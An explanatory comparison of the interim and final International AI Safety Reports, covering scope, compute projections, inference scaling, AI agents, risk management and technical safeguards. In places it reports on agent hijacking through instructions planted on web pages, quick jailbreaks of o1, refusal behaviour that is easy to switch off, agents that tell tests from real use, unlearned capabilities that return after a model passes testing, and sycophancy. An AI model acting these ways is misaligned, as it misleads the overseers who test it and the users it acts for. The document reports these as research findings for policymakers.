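# What changed between the interim and final International AI Safety Reports, May 2024 to January 2025

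## What are the two reports, and how did the first become the second?

The International AI Safety Report synthesizes published research for policymakers. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause, and which technical methods might limit that harm. General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. The contributors reviewed existing research rather than running new experiments, and judged where experts agree, where they disagree, and how strong the evidence is.

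The first edition came out in two stages. The Interim Report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared on 17 May 2024. The final report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025, and its authors call it the first full report.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The project began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose models. According to the summit chair's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), Bengio was to summarise existing research without producing new material or making policy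 or regulatory recommendations.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out detailed rules on 1 February 2024. Each country at the summit could nominate a member to an Expert Advisory Panel, which would comment on drafts. Bengio had the final say on scope, choice of writers and wording. The rules repeated the ban on policy recommendations and scheduled two publications, for the second and fourth quarters of 2024.

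The Interim Report came out on schedule for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The final report came out a few weeks late. Its cut-off for new evidence was 5 December 2024, and Bengio presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model between the cut-off and publication, so the final report opens with a note from Bengio about the model.

According to Electronic Specifier's *Expertise drives international AI safety report*, the government dropped "State of the Science" from the report's name when it announced the panel. The January 2025 report has a shorter title than the May 2024 one, but its cover keeps the older name as a subtitle. Bengio's team has since published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full report in February 2026.

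Anyone comparing the wording needs the government's May 2024 PDF of the Interim Report, because the team revised Bengio's preprint of it in April 2025. For example, the preprint's opening pages list Sören Mindermann as "Scientific Lead" instead of the original "Scientific Coordinator".

### What both texts are about

The Bletchley countries asked for a study of frontier AI, but both reports cover "general-purpose AI". The subject is still close to what they asked for, because both reports concentrate on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best of its day. The interim report's examples, in May 2024, were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. The final report's examples, in January 2025, were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. AlphaFold-3 qualifies because both definitions include systems that can do a wide range of tasks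 within one field.

Both reports also distinguish an AI model from an AI system. A model is the trained mathematical core, and a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-4. The distinction matters for safety because someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gets the model without the system's filter.

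The final report tidied the definition of general-purpose AI but left its coverage practically the same. In the Interim Report, a system counted as general-purpose if it ran on a general-purpose model or on a specialised model derived from one. In the final report, a general-purpose model stays general-purpose even after someone adapts it to a narrower job, and any system built on it counts too. The final report adds that adapting a model can mean training it further on a smaller dataset, prompting it in particular ways, or building it into a larger system.

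Both reports exclude autonomous weapons and narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. The May 2024 report attributed its focus on general-purpose AI partly to limited time, and also to the technology's fast progress and little-studied risks. The January 2025 report gave only the last two reasons, so the focus no longer looked partly provisional.

"Compute" means the computing resources needed to train and run AI models. The Interim Report's glossary defines it mainly as clusters of graphics processors, while the final report's definition also includes software and data centres. Researchers often measure compute by counting arithmetic operations. According to the Interim Report, the largest training runs of 2023 used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

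### Who wrote them, and who commented

| | Interim Report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 75 | 96 |
| Named writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Advisory panel | Nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN | The same, plus the OECD |
| Organisations thanked for comments | 5, all based in the UK | 19 listed as civil society, 14 as industry |
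| Main text | About 85 pages | About 215 pages |

All sixteen of the original writers stayed and thirteen joined them, so nearly half of the final writing group was new. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer both times. New senior advisers included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Changes in judgement between the two reports may therefore reflect new people as well as new evidence.

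The treatment of companies changed more sharply. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the Interim Report to avoid conflicts of interest. But he used the same report to invite companies to submit evidence for the next one, because they had driven most of the recent advances and published much of the research on managing risks. The final report's industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, but not OpenAI.

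The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the final text, states that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. It also states that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". Taken literally, the two statements conflict, since a comment that a writer adopts has influenced the text. The sensible reading is that nobody outside the writing team had a veto. The acknowledgements give only the reviewers' names, so readers cannot trace a sentence to a particular company.

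As a further safeguard, both reports mark with an asterisk the references that come from AI companies, including preprints with at least half their authors at such a company. Bengio also writes in both forewords that the British government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. That assurance was needed because the same government commissioned the work and housed its secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute.

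### How the final report is built

The main text grew to two and a half times its earlier length. Page counts are only a rough measure of emphasis, because they include figures and definition boxes, and the final report has many of both. For example, boxes in at least three sections define an AI agent as a system that plans and acts towards a goal over several steps with little or no human oversight.

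Those boxes are part of a new template. Sections in both reports open with a summary headed "Key information". In the final report, the sections on individual risks generally then define their key terms, and each includes a passage beginning "Since the publication of the Interim Report". Towards the end, they cover the main gaps in the evidence and the difficulties policymakers face.

The section on cyberattacks is typical. It defines terms such as "zero-day vulnerability", a security flaw that nobody has yet patched. Its news since May 2024 includes an AI system's discovery of a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used software program. One gap it identifies is a shortage of human baselines, since it is hard to interpret an AI system's success at a hacking task without knowing how long a person needs for it. It also describes a difficulty for policymakers, who could weaken defences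 by restricting research on AI-enabled attacks.

That last element was the writers' attempt to be useful without breaking the Bletchley rule. The final report describes the trade-off and leaves the choice to governments, although deciding which difficulties deserve a policymaker's attention is itself a judgement about policy.

The obvious place to start comparing the two texts is the final report's "since the publication" passages. In them, the writers also acknowledge where little had happened, as with market concentration, on which they report that the earlier consensus still held. These passages show what was new, but a reader has to compare the two contents pages to find what the writers moved or dropped.

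In the foreword, Bengio gives a shorter account of the changes. He says that new models did markedly better on tests of programming and scientific reasoning, and that many companies were investing in AI agents. He also says that the contributors tried to make every section more rigorous, added topics such as open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and "restructured the report to be more relevant to policymakers".

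Two of these claims are easy to confirm. The Interim Report stated that it would not discuss the pros and cons of open models in detail, and the final report has a section of about eight pages on them. The restructuring is visible in the template. Greater rigour, which was first on Bengio's list of improvements eight months earlier, is harder to check from outside.

### What the Chair promised and what one panel member disputed

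That list is in a "Chair's note" at the end of the Interim Report. In the note, Bengio explains that the short deadline left many important issues untouched or only briefly covered, and names aspects that the next report might improve.

He expected it to draw on more research, to be more explicit in some cases about how convincing a study's methods were, and to reach more nuanced and concise assessments. The final report clearly draws on more research. Its numbered references reach about 850 by the end of the privacy section, compared with about 600 at the same point in the Interim Report. There are also signs that it is more explicit about methods. In the section on manipulating public opinion, it cites a review in which only eight of 99 studies of fake news had tried to measure its direct effects. Elsewhere it warns that a survey of 1,403 British adults about deepfakes was limited in size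 and not globally representative. At 215 pages, the final report is hard to call concise, though its template makes individual answers easier to find.

Bengio also wanted more depth on two subjects. The section on environmental risks grew from about one page to eleven and added an estimate that AI accounts for roughly 0.1% to 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions. The section on the global "AI divide" grew from about one page to four. Bengio had written of a divide that keeps people from enjoying AI's benefits equally, but the longer section, now titled "Global AI R&D divide", is mostly about who has the chips, money and skilled researchers to build the technology. The section on labour markets discusses unequal gains from using it.

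The note's two remaining promises were to take evidence from companies and civil society, and to specify more precisely which kinds of AI were in scope. The reviewer lists address the first. The revised definitions partly address the second, along with a frank passage on how hard it is to say when a model trained on biological data becomes "general-purpose".

A page headed "Differing views" follows the Chair's note. Under the project's rules, panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their objections recorded. The page names only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who raised two objections.

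One criticism was about tone. Seoighe found the Interim Report excessively negative and worried that policymakers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would undermine the report's effect on them. The final report seems to address some of this. Near the beginning, it states that in most applications, most of the time, AI makes people and organisations more effective. Its key findings acknowledge that uncertainty about AI "can evoke fatalism" and reply that human choices will determine AI's future. The Interim Report already contained a version of that reply, so only the emphasis changed. The benefits of AI, which the final report now calls vast, remain outside its scope.

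Seoighe's other complaint concerned omissions. He asked for an assessment of what generative AI does to education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, along with the range of regulatory approaches that might help. He also called the absence of human rights assessments, carried out before anyone deploys a system, a significant omission. The final text meets these requests unevenly:

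- **Information and democracy:** the section on manipulating public opinion covers the possible erosion of trust in true as well as false information.
- **Education:** the subject has no section of its own. Cheating by students appears as an example of a risk that spread within a year.
- **Regulation:** the writers mention some existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act, but they do not compare regulatory approaches. A full answer would have sat awkwardly with the ban on policy recommendations.
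- **Human rights assessments:** the overview of risk management calls them highly relevant to AI systems of all kinds. That amounts to a sentence, plus an entry on impact assessments in a table of methods.

Seoighe was still on the panel in January 2025. The final report's contents page lists no "Differing views" section, but this is weak evidence that the panel had come to agree, since the rules also allowed dissent in footnotes and a member could decline to have an objection printed. The contributors still write in the opening pages that they disagree "on several questions, minor and major".

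## What changed in the account of AI capabilities, computing power and agents?

The contributors still disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Both reports allow for slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, with expert support for each possibility. Most of the growth rates behind that forecast also stayed the same. The larger changes were in the evidence on what models could do, where OpenAI's o1 model made a big difference within months, and in the attention given to AI agents.

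### Growth rates and projections

The Interim Report and the final report give these estimates for the most advanced models:

| | Interim Report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4x a year | 4x a year |
| Training dataset size | 2.5x a year | 2.5x a year |
| Energy used in training | 3x a year | 3x a year |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.3x a year | 1.3x a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5x to 3x a year | 3x a year ("higher uncertainty") |
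| Largest training runs by end of 2026, relative to 2023 | 40x to 100x the compute | About 100x the compute |
| Algorithmic gain by end of 2026 | 3x to 20x | About 27x |
| Largest training runs by 2030 | No figure | 10,000x the compute |

Algorithmic efficiency rises when better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. The interim report estimated that it was growing 1.5x to 3x a year, and the final report's central estimate was 3x. Over three years, growth of 1.5x a year multiplies efficiency by about 3.4, while 3x a year multiplies it by 27.

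The final report's higher figure doesn't seem to come from new measurements. Both reports cite the same finding that the compute language models need for a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, or roughly 23x over three years, which is close to the Interim Report's upper figure of 20x. The final report rounds the yearly gain up to 3x before compounding it, which raises the three-year figure from 23x to 27x.

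The compute projection also narrowed to the top of its earlier range. At 4x a year, compute grows 64-fold in three years and 100-fold in about three years and four months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach 100x in the summer of 2026.

The revisions to compute and algorithms compound. When the two are multiplied together, the interim report's figures imply that the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would have between 120 and 2,000 times the effective compute of those in 2023. The final report's figures imply about 2,700 times as much. The final report's executive summary gives the compute figure but mentions better algorithms without a number, so its readers could easily miss this change.

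### Could the trend last until 2030?

The interim report, in May 2024, described an ongoing debate about whether, and for how long, developers could keep scaling up so quickly. The final report, in January 2025, concluded that the trend could likely continue until about 2030. The main new evidence was Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an August 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, and two of the final report's writers worked there.

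The study estimates how large a training run could be by 2030 under four physical constraints. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so a run 10,000 times larger would take 2 × 10²⁹.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
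| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 training run would be 5,000 times larger. But chips should be four times as efficient by then, lower numerical precision should halve the power needed, and runs should last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or some 6 gigawatts. US data centres were using about 20 gigawatts in total, on average, when the study came out. A single campus might supply 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so a developer might have to spread one run over several regions.

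Chips are the next constraint, with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory the tightest parts of the supply chain. The data estimate assumes that images, video and audio could roughly triple the stock of usable data. It is the most uncertain of the four estimates, since its upper end is more than 3,000 times its lower end.

The delays arise because a model processes each batch of training data layer by layer and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Adding chips doesn't remove that wait. Developers can make the batches bigger, but past a certain size the model learns little more from each one.

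However, the 10,000x figure lies within the ranges for power, chips and data, so the trend would break before 2030 if any of the three came in at its lower end. The study also claims only that this growth is feasible, leaving open whether anyone will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The final report adds that it is unclear how so much compute would translate into better capabilities.

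The judgement on energy changed, although both reports cite the same data centre, which has a 960-megawatt power supply and had recently been bought by a compute provider. The Interim Report says this is enough power for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's, but warns that growth at the current pace would need more energy within a few years. The final report cites the data centre as part of the evidence that energy probably won't stop that growth this decade.

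### Did the projection for 2026 come true?

With less than a month of 2026 left, the public record doesn't support the projection. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute and ten times the Interim Report's figure for the largest runs of 2023. The final report uses both baselines in different places, and Grok 4 falls short of both 40x and 100x on either one.

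Developers may have done larger training runs that outsiders don't know about, because they often keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI has had to infer some models' training compute from their benchmark scores.

The hardware for a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's probably exists. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected the number of such runs possible each month to more than double by the end of 2026. The larger run would therefore have taken up to five months using the whole of the largest data center in late 2025, and would take less than two and a half months using the largest one expected by the end of 2026.

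If no such run has happened, the most likely reason is that companies preferred to use their chips for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes heavy spending on experiments, which researchers use to find an efficient training recipe before committing to a long run. Grok 4's developer trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The use of less compute than expected is therefore weak evidence that models are less capable than expected.

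It is too early to tell whether the 2030 projection will hold. To get from Grok 4's level to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030, the computing power used for the largest training run would have to grow by about 4.5x a year from now on. Epoch AI (2026) puts the trend since 2020 at 5x a year, compared with 4x in both reports. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing at only 2.5x a year. If both rates held, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to roughly double each year, unless it also ran for longer.

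Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Construction time also limits growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* allows one to three years to build a very large data centre. Even so, the institute's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, found that the trends in compute, data and energy could continue to the end of the decade.

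### Inference scaling and o1

All these figures concern training. The most important technical news in the final report is inference scaling, which lets a trained model use more computation on each problem a user gives it. The model might write a long "chain of thought", breaking the problem into steps and trying several approaches before answering. Or it might produce many answers, from which the system selects one.

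The Interim Report already mentions prompting a model to "think step-by-step" and choosing among several candidate answers, but it classes these techniques as cheap improvements that a developer can add after training. Eight months later, the final report treats the extra computation they use as a second kind of scaling, which might sustain progress if larger training runs bring diminishing returns.

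OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the reason. OpenAI trained it on chains of thought that it had generated itself, using the difference between those that led to correct answers and those that did not. The final report gives its results on two difficult tests:

- **GPQA Diamond** is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which people without a relevant doctorate cannot answer reliably even with internet access. GPT-4 scored 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024. A preview version of o1 reached 70% that September, matching experts with a PhD in the field of each question.
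- **A qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad** produced a wider gap. The o1 model scored 83%, compared with 13% for GPT-4o.

These scores don't isolate the effect of thinking time, because o1's training differed as well. Two studies that varied the computation at the time of use provide better evidence. In both, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of that computation. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes several times as much computation as the last, so inference scaling can solve hard problems but is expensive.

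The final report also cites evidence that o1's reasoning was fragile. When researchers inserted obviously irrelevant sentences into primary school word problems, the preview version's accuracy fell by 17.5%. Two studies found that error rates rose faster with the number of reasoning steps than a constant chance of error per step would predict. Some researchers concluded that such models "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning". The report describes expert opinion as mixed, which seems right, since a system can match a PhD on one test and still make mistakes on another because of a distracting sentence.

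### What AI could not do

Each report lists tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could or could not perform. The tasks listed as possible were harder in the final report. "Writing short computer programs" became small to medium-sized software engineering tasks, and textbook problems in mathematics and science went up to graduate level. New entries included making images that are hard to tell from real photographs.

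Both reports list three things that AI cannot do. Useful robotic tasks, such as household work, and consistently avoiding false statements are on both lists, with little change. The third entry changed from "developing entirely novel complex ideas" in May 2024 to independently carrying out long projects, such as several days of programming or research, in January 2025.

The swap makes the list easier to test, because it is easier to observe whether a system finishes a week's work than to agree on whether an idea is entirely novel. It also fits the growing interest in agents, whose commercial value depends on how long they can work without help.

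The new entry quickly became outdated for programming. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### The note on o3

OpenAI's early results for o3, the successor to o1, came after the December cut-off, so the final report was slightly out of date when it was published. Several of its main findings, including those on the pace of progress, have markers referring readers to Bengio's two-page note on the o3 results.

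The results covered programming, advanced mathematics, abstract reasoning and science. On some tests, o3 did better than many, but not all, human experts. Bengio, the report's Chair, singles out a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". It is unusual for a consensus report to show that its Chair's own expectations had been too low.

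Bengio infers that progress may stay fast or even accelerate. This is closer to the faster of the report's three scenarios, but it does not rule out the slowest. In the note, he also cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that researchers were reducing the cost of inference scaling. He asks readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He does not revise those assessments, because OpenAI had not released o3 and he had no public information on how it handled open-ended work.

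### AI agents

The Interim Report lists agents last among the seven technical risk factors in section 4.4.1. In the final report, they appear in the foreword, the key findings and the chapter on capabilities. They also come first in a list of six technical challenges for risk management. The final report drops the chapter on cross-cutting risk factors and moves much of the material from section 4.4.1 into this list.

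The interim and final reports make the same basic argument about agents. Developers build them to reduce the need for human involvement, because that makes work faster and cheaper. But with less human oversight, accidents are more likely and criminals can automate more of their work. The final report adds evidence that agents were starting to work.

The interim report of May 2024 said that agents scored low on complex, economically useful tasks but were improving quickly. The final report of January 2025 cited an evaluation of 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models. The best models succeeded at nearly 40% of them with "scaffolding", the extra software that lets a model plan and use tools. People limited to 30 minutes per task did about as well. On seven harder tasks, modelled on AI research, o1 made some progress on two but completed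 neither.

Another measure was SWE-bench, which tests whether a system can resolve real software problems such as bugs. The chapter on capabilities reports that the best success rate on a high-quality subset of the benchmark rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. The section on technical challenges reports a rise from 26% to 42% since the Interim Report and does not mention the subset. The difference between these figures matters less than the rise from 2% in October 2023.

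The most informative comparison came from Wijk and colleagues (2024), who gave AI agents and expert human engineers the same open-ended tasks in AI research engineering. The agents did better when given two hours or less, and the humans did better when given eight hours or more. The final report's main text describes this as a difference between shorter and longer tasks, but according to the caption to its graph, the time allowed varied. The agents made quick progress at first but gained less from extra time than the humans did, which fits the entry about long projects on the "cannot" list.

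The study is also relevant to the speed of AI progress, because engineering takes up the largest share of time in AI research. If agents can do more of that engineering, they could help build later AI systems. The interim report raised this possibility in a short paragraph. The final report discusses it at greater length and includes it in the key points on future capabilities, but notes that its effect on the pace of progress had received little study.

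The executive summary of the final report names four difficulties that agents might create. Loss of control, in which AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, was already in the Interim Report's passage on agents, but the other three were not:

- Users might not always know what their own agents are doing.
- Attackers might "hijack" an agent by leaving instructions where it will come across them, for example on a web page.
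- Agents might interact with one another in ways that create complex new risks.

Hijacking is the most concrete of these risks because it exploits an agent's main selling point, its ability to act. An agent with access to someone's accounts can carry out a malicious instruction it reads, rather than just giving a bad answer as a chatbot might.

Some researchers had raised a more fundamental problem about future systems. If an agent can plan far ahead and can tell a test from real use, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. At the time this was largely an argument about the future, since most agents were not yet reliable enough for widespread use. Providers have since built far more capacity to run agents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this capacity grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing capacity in general.

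## What changed in the treatment of risk management and technical safeguards?

The interim report split this subject between a seven-page chapter near the middle on studying AI systems and a fifteen-page chapter at the end on making them safer, and discussed all the risks in between. The final report has one 57-page chapter that follows the order of risk management: an overview, the general obstacles, identifying and assessing risks, and then mitigating and monitoring them. This arrangement is easier for policymakers to use because a test result matters mostly for what a developer does next.

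The new chapter also includes five pages on what the Interim Report called cross-cutting risk factors, conditions that contribute to several risks at once. With those factors counted in both reports, the subject's share of the main pages fell from nearly a third in the Interim Report to slightly more than a quarter in the final report.

### Tools and practices

The four-page section 5.1 of the Interim Report already covers several ideas that look new in the January 2025 report. These include Delphi studies, which pool the forecasts of a group of experts, and uplift studies, which test how much better people do a harmful task with AI than without it. The section also covers capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer promises to take particular precautions. It includes safety cases, in which a developer has to argue from evidence that a product is safe enough,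 and defence in depth, which means layering protections so that one may hold when another fails.

The final report surrounds these with more tools, and its overview arranges 26 practices in five stages. The main differences, including a few from the later section on assessment, are:

| Stage | In both reports | Only in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Consulting experts and affected communities; Delphi studies | Risk taxonomies; threat modelling as a named method; scenario analysis; hazard and operability studies; crowd audits |
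| Assessing them | Benchmarks; red-teaming; audits; uplift studies; safety analysis | Long-term impact assessment as a separate layer of testing |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Risk and capability thresholds | Risk tolerance; risk matrices; the bowtie method; compute thresholds |
| Mitigating them | Safety by design; defence in depth; safety cases | Staged release; licences and acceptable use policies |
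| Governing the process | Documentation; incident databases | Risk registers; whistleblower protection; the "three lines of defence" |

A risk matrix ranks risks by likelihood and impact. The bowtie method diagrams an accident's causes on one side and its consequences on the other, which separates prevention from damage control. The three lines of defence model assigns owning, overseeing and auditing a risk to different people.

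Most of these additions come from older industries. The final report lists oil companies and national governments as users of the bowtie method, and cites financial institutions that use risk matrices to assess credit risk. It also acknowledges that most of the risk management efforts it describes are not validated, standardised or widely used. The longer list is therefore better evidence of what AI companies could adopt than of what they had adopted.

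Where both reports describe the same tool, the final one usually covers its limits in more detail. It notes that a dangerous capability is only one indicator of risk. It also discusses thresholds based on training compute, which is easy to measure early but is an unreliable guide to risk. It extends defence in depth beyond the model itself, for example to controls on laboratory equipment, but warns that such layers generally can't manage the more complex systemic risks, meaning harm from the wide deployment of AI across society.

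Both reports compare AI with nuclear power, where regulators set limits on the estimated probability of an accident. The Interim Report gives a figure, a chance below one in a million that radioactivity escapes beyond the plant, but the final report omits it. The omission makes a difference between the two fields harder to see, because no developer can calculate a comparable figure for a general-purpose model.

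### Testing and audits

Both reports describe testing as spot checks, which can find faults but can't show that there are none. The final report sorts testing methods into four layers: testing the model on fixed tasks, having a red team attack it, trying it in realistic use, and following its long-term effects on people and society.

The final International AI Safety Report also adds the criticism that AI developers mostly build a model and test it afterwards, whereas conventional safety engineers analyse hazards before they finish a design. It argues that this "build-then-test" culture leads developers to overlook or misjudge serious risks.

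The chapter's list of technical obstacles begins with the difficulties that AI agents create and also includes an "evaluation gap". Companies and governments had made commitments that depended on good safety tests, but the tests were not yet good enough. The chapter gives OpenAI's o1 as an example. Users found ways around its safety training within days of its release, and within three weeks researchers had publicised a reliable method for doing so.

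Auditors' poor access to models makes the gap worse. The Interim Report said that companies often gave independent auditors too little access to their models and too little information about how they had built them. The final report adds that some companies gave evaluators only several days with a new model, but there was also some progress. The American and British AI Safety Institutes had published their pre-release evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers were also developing audits inside "secure enclaves", protected computing environments that could keep a model's weights hidden from the auditor and the details of the audit hidden from the developer.

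The rebuilt chapter covers audit findings in less detail. The Interim Report divided audits into those of training data, of the development process, and of how people use the finished system. It also described a data audit that the *New York Times* cited heavily in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The rebuilt chapter drops the three-part division and concentrates on what auditors would need for their work.

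### The evidence dilemma

The main new idea in the chapter is the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on a risk early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, their measures may come too late to work. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities sometimes jump, so a risk can appear quickly. The final report gives the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the more governments gain by preparing for it instead of reacting. But they have to start preparing while the evidence is thin, when nobody can be sure that the risk will appear, or even that it hasn't appeared already.

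Cheating illustrates the speed well, but it's a mild case because schools can change how they set exams. The dilemma is hardest for irreversible harms, where the argument has to rest on what might happen.

Companies and governments were developing two kinds of framework for responding to risk. Some required specific precautions when new evidence of risk appeared. One company, for example, had promised several layers of defence against misuse once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Other frameworks required developers to provide evidence that a model was safe, such as a safety case, before releasing it.

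When evidence is missing, a trigger allows the release to go ahead until a test detects danger, while a requirement to show safety holds it back. Both approaches need trustworthy tests, which the evaluation gap rules out for now. The final International AI Safety Report claims only that these frameworks "may reduce" the dilemma, which seems about right.

The Interim Report already contained half of the idea in section 4.4.2, on societal risk factors. It explained that regulation tends to lag behind AI and that a fix may be out of date by the time it takes effect, but it did not discuss the downsides of acting too soon.

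The final report also softened the description of what regulators need. In May 2024, the interim report said the challenge was to create flexible rules that would keep the pace of AI development and deployment "manageable from a public safety perspective", which left room for governments to slow AI down. The January 2025 report took that pace as given and said the challenge was to create flexible rules "robust to technological change over time".

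### Competition and the information gap

Section 4.4.2 also contained the argument about competition. Training a leading model is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so the company in front can take most of the market. Developers therefore have a reason to hurry, even if safety suffers.

The final report adds cost figures of an estimated $40 million to train GPT-4 and a few cents to answer a query. It also says that society, rather than the developer, may bear much of the cost of any harm, and that the harm may come long after the decision that caused it. A new concern is that if important sectors come to depend on a few AI companies, governments may feel obliged to save those companies from failure, which could encourage them to take bigger risks.

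The evidence that competition leads AI companies to neglect safety is indirect. The final report cites early airlines, which sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares competitive, and acknowledges a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market. It also adds the counterargument that a risky release could damage a company's reputation and so give it a reason to be careful. The Interim Report warned that countries might attract AI companies through lax regulation, but the corresponding section of the final report omits this. The final report's executive summary keeps only the general point that governments may do less about risk when they feel international competition.

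The information gap is the difference between what AI companies know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know. Companies often share little, especially before a model's wide release, citing both commercial and safety reasons. This makes it harder for others to help manage new risks.

Section 4.4.2 of the interim report treated secrecy mainly as a legal problem. If outsiders can't see how a company trained a model, it is hard to establish who is liable for the harm it does. The final report keeps that point and adds that much of the expertise is in private companies, which can leave officials without the technical knowledge they need. Secrecy probably also worsens the evidence dilemma, because companies may already have some of the evidence that governments are waiting for.

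### The safeguards compared

Neither report found a method that reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. The final report has more evidence about why.

In adversarial training, developers construct inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. The Interim Report calls this a principal method of making models more robust, but the final report says it helps "only to a limited extent". Attackers and defenders had both learned to use knowledge of models' internal workings, and attackers still had the advantage. One study found that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way, which makes refusal easy to switch off. But in another study, a system that had seen a single example of a type of attack then defended against that type more than 95% of the time. That result supports detecting attacks and fixing weaknesses quickly, since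 nobody can anticipate every attack.

Developers commonly use human feedback to train models to produce answers that people rate highly. Both reports warn that raters make mistakes and that chatbots learn to agree with their users. The final report adds a study of especially hard questions, in which this training made mistakes harder for people to spot but did not make the answers more accurate.

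The Interim Report had suggested more and better feedback as one way to improve. But more feedback from people who can't check the answers could make this problem worse, so how well people check matters more than how much feedback they give. One proposal is to have a model debate itself while a person judges. Early studies found some benefit from training models this way, but only on a simple reading task, and results in areas such as mathematics were mixed.

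**Interpretability.** In May 2024 researchers could thoroughly explain only how very small networks did very simple tasks. By January 2025 they could automatically find patterns in larger models that correspond to particular people, places or errors in code. The final report said it was still unclear whether this would be useful enough to guide training and testing. If it does, it might favour developers of closed models, because attackers can't see inside those models.

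Researchers use unlearning to try to remove a dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, from a trained model. The interim report says these methods can help but often aren't robust. The final report is more critical and says they often suppress the capability without removing it. A model could then pass a test for dangerous knowledge and recover that knowledge later.

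Both reports recommend monitoring systems in use with several layers of checks, such as filters on inputs and outputs. The final report says more about the drawbacks of these checks, including delays and possible losses of privacy. It also makes a weaker claim about human supervision. The Interim Report calls a "human in the loop" essential in high-stakes decisions, whereas the final report says that one "can be essential" and adds that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

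Hardware-enabled mechanisms are the clearest addition in the final report. In principle, a chip could help to verify where and when a developer used it, and for what kind of model, without revealing the model. Countries that distrust each other might use such chips to check that both were keeping an agreement. The chapter describes the mechanisms as "emerging as a more reliable and trustworthy alternative" to software monitoring or self-reporting, but according to the executive summary, reliable ones do not yet exist. The summary is safer to rely on, since the chapter also warns that nobody had proven the mechanisms at scale and that a well-resourced attacker might compromise some of them.

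The final report is somewhat more hopeful about privacy methods. The Interim Report expected that hardware protections might one day let people run large models without exposing sensitive data. The final report judged that "confidential computing" on Nvidia's H100 chips was usable with large models, though incomplete. Smaller models could also run entirely on a phone, so personal data need not leave it. Older problems remained. For example, differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training to limit what a model learns about any one person, can make the model less accurate.

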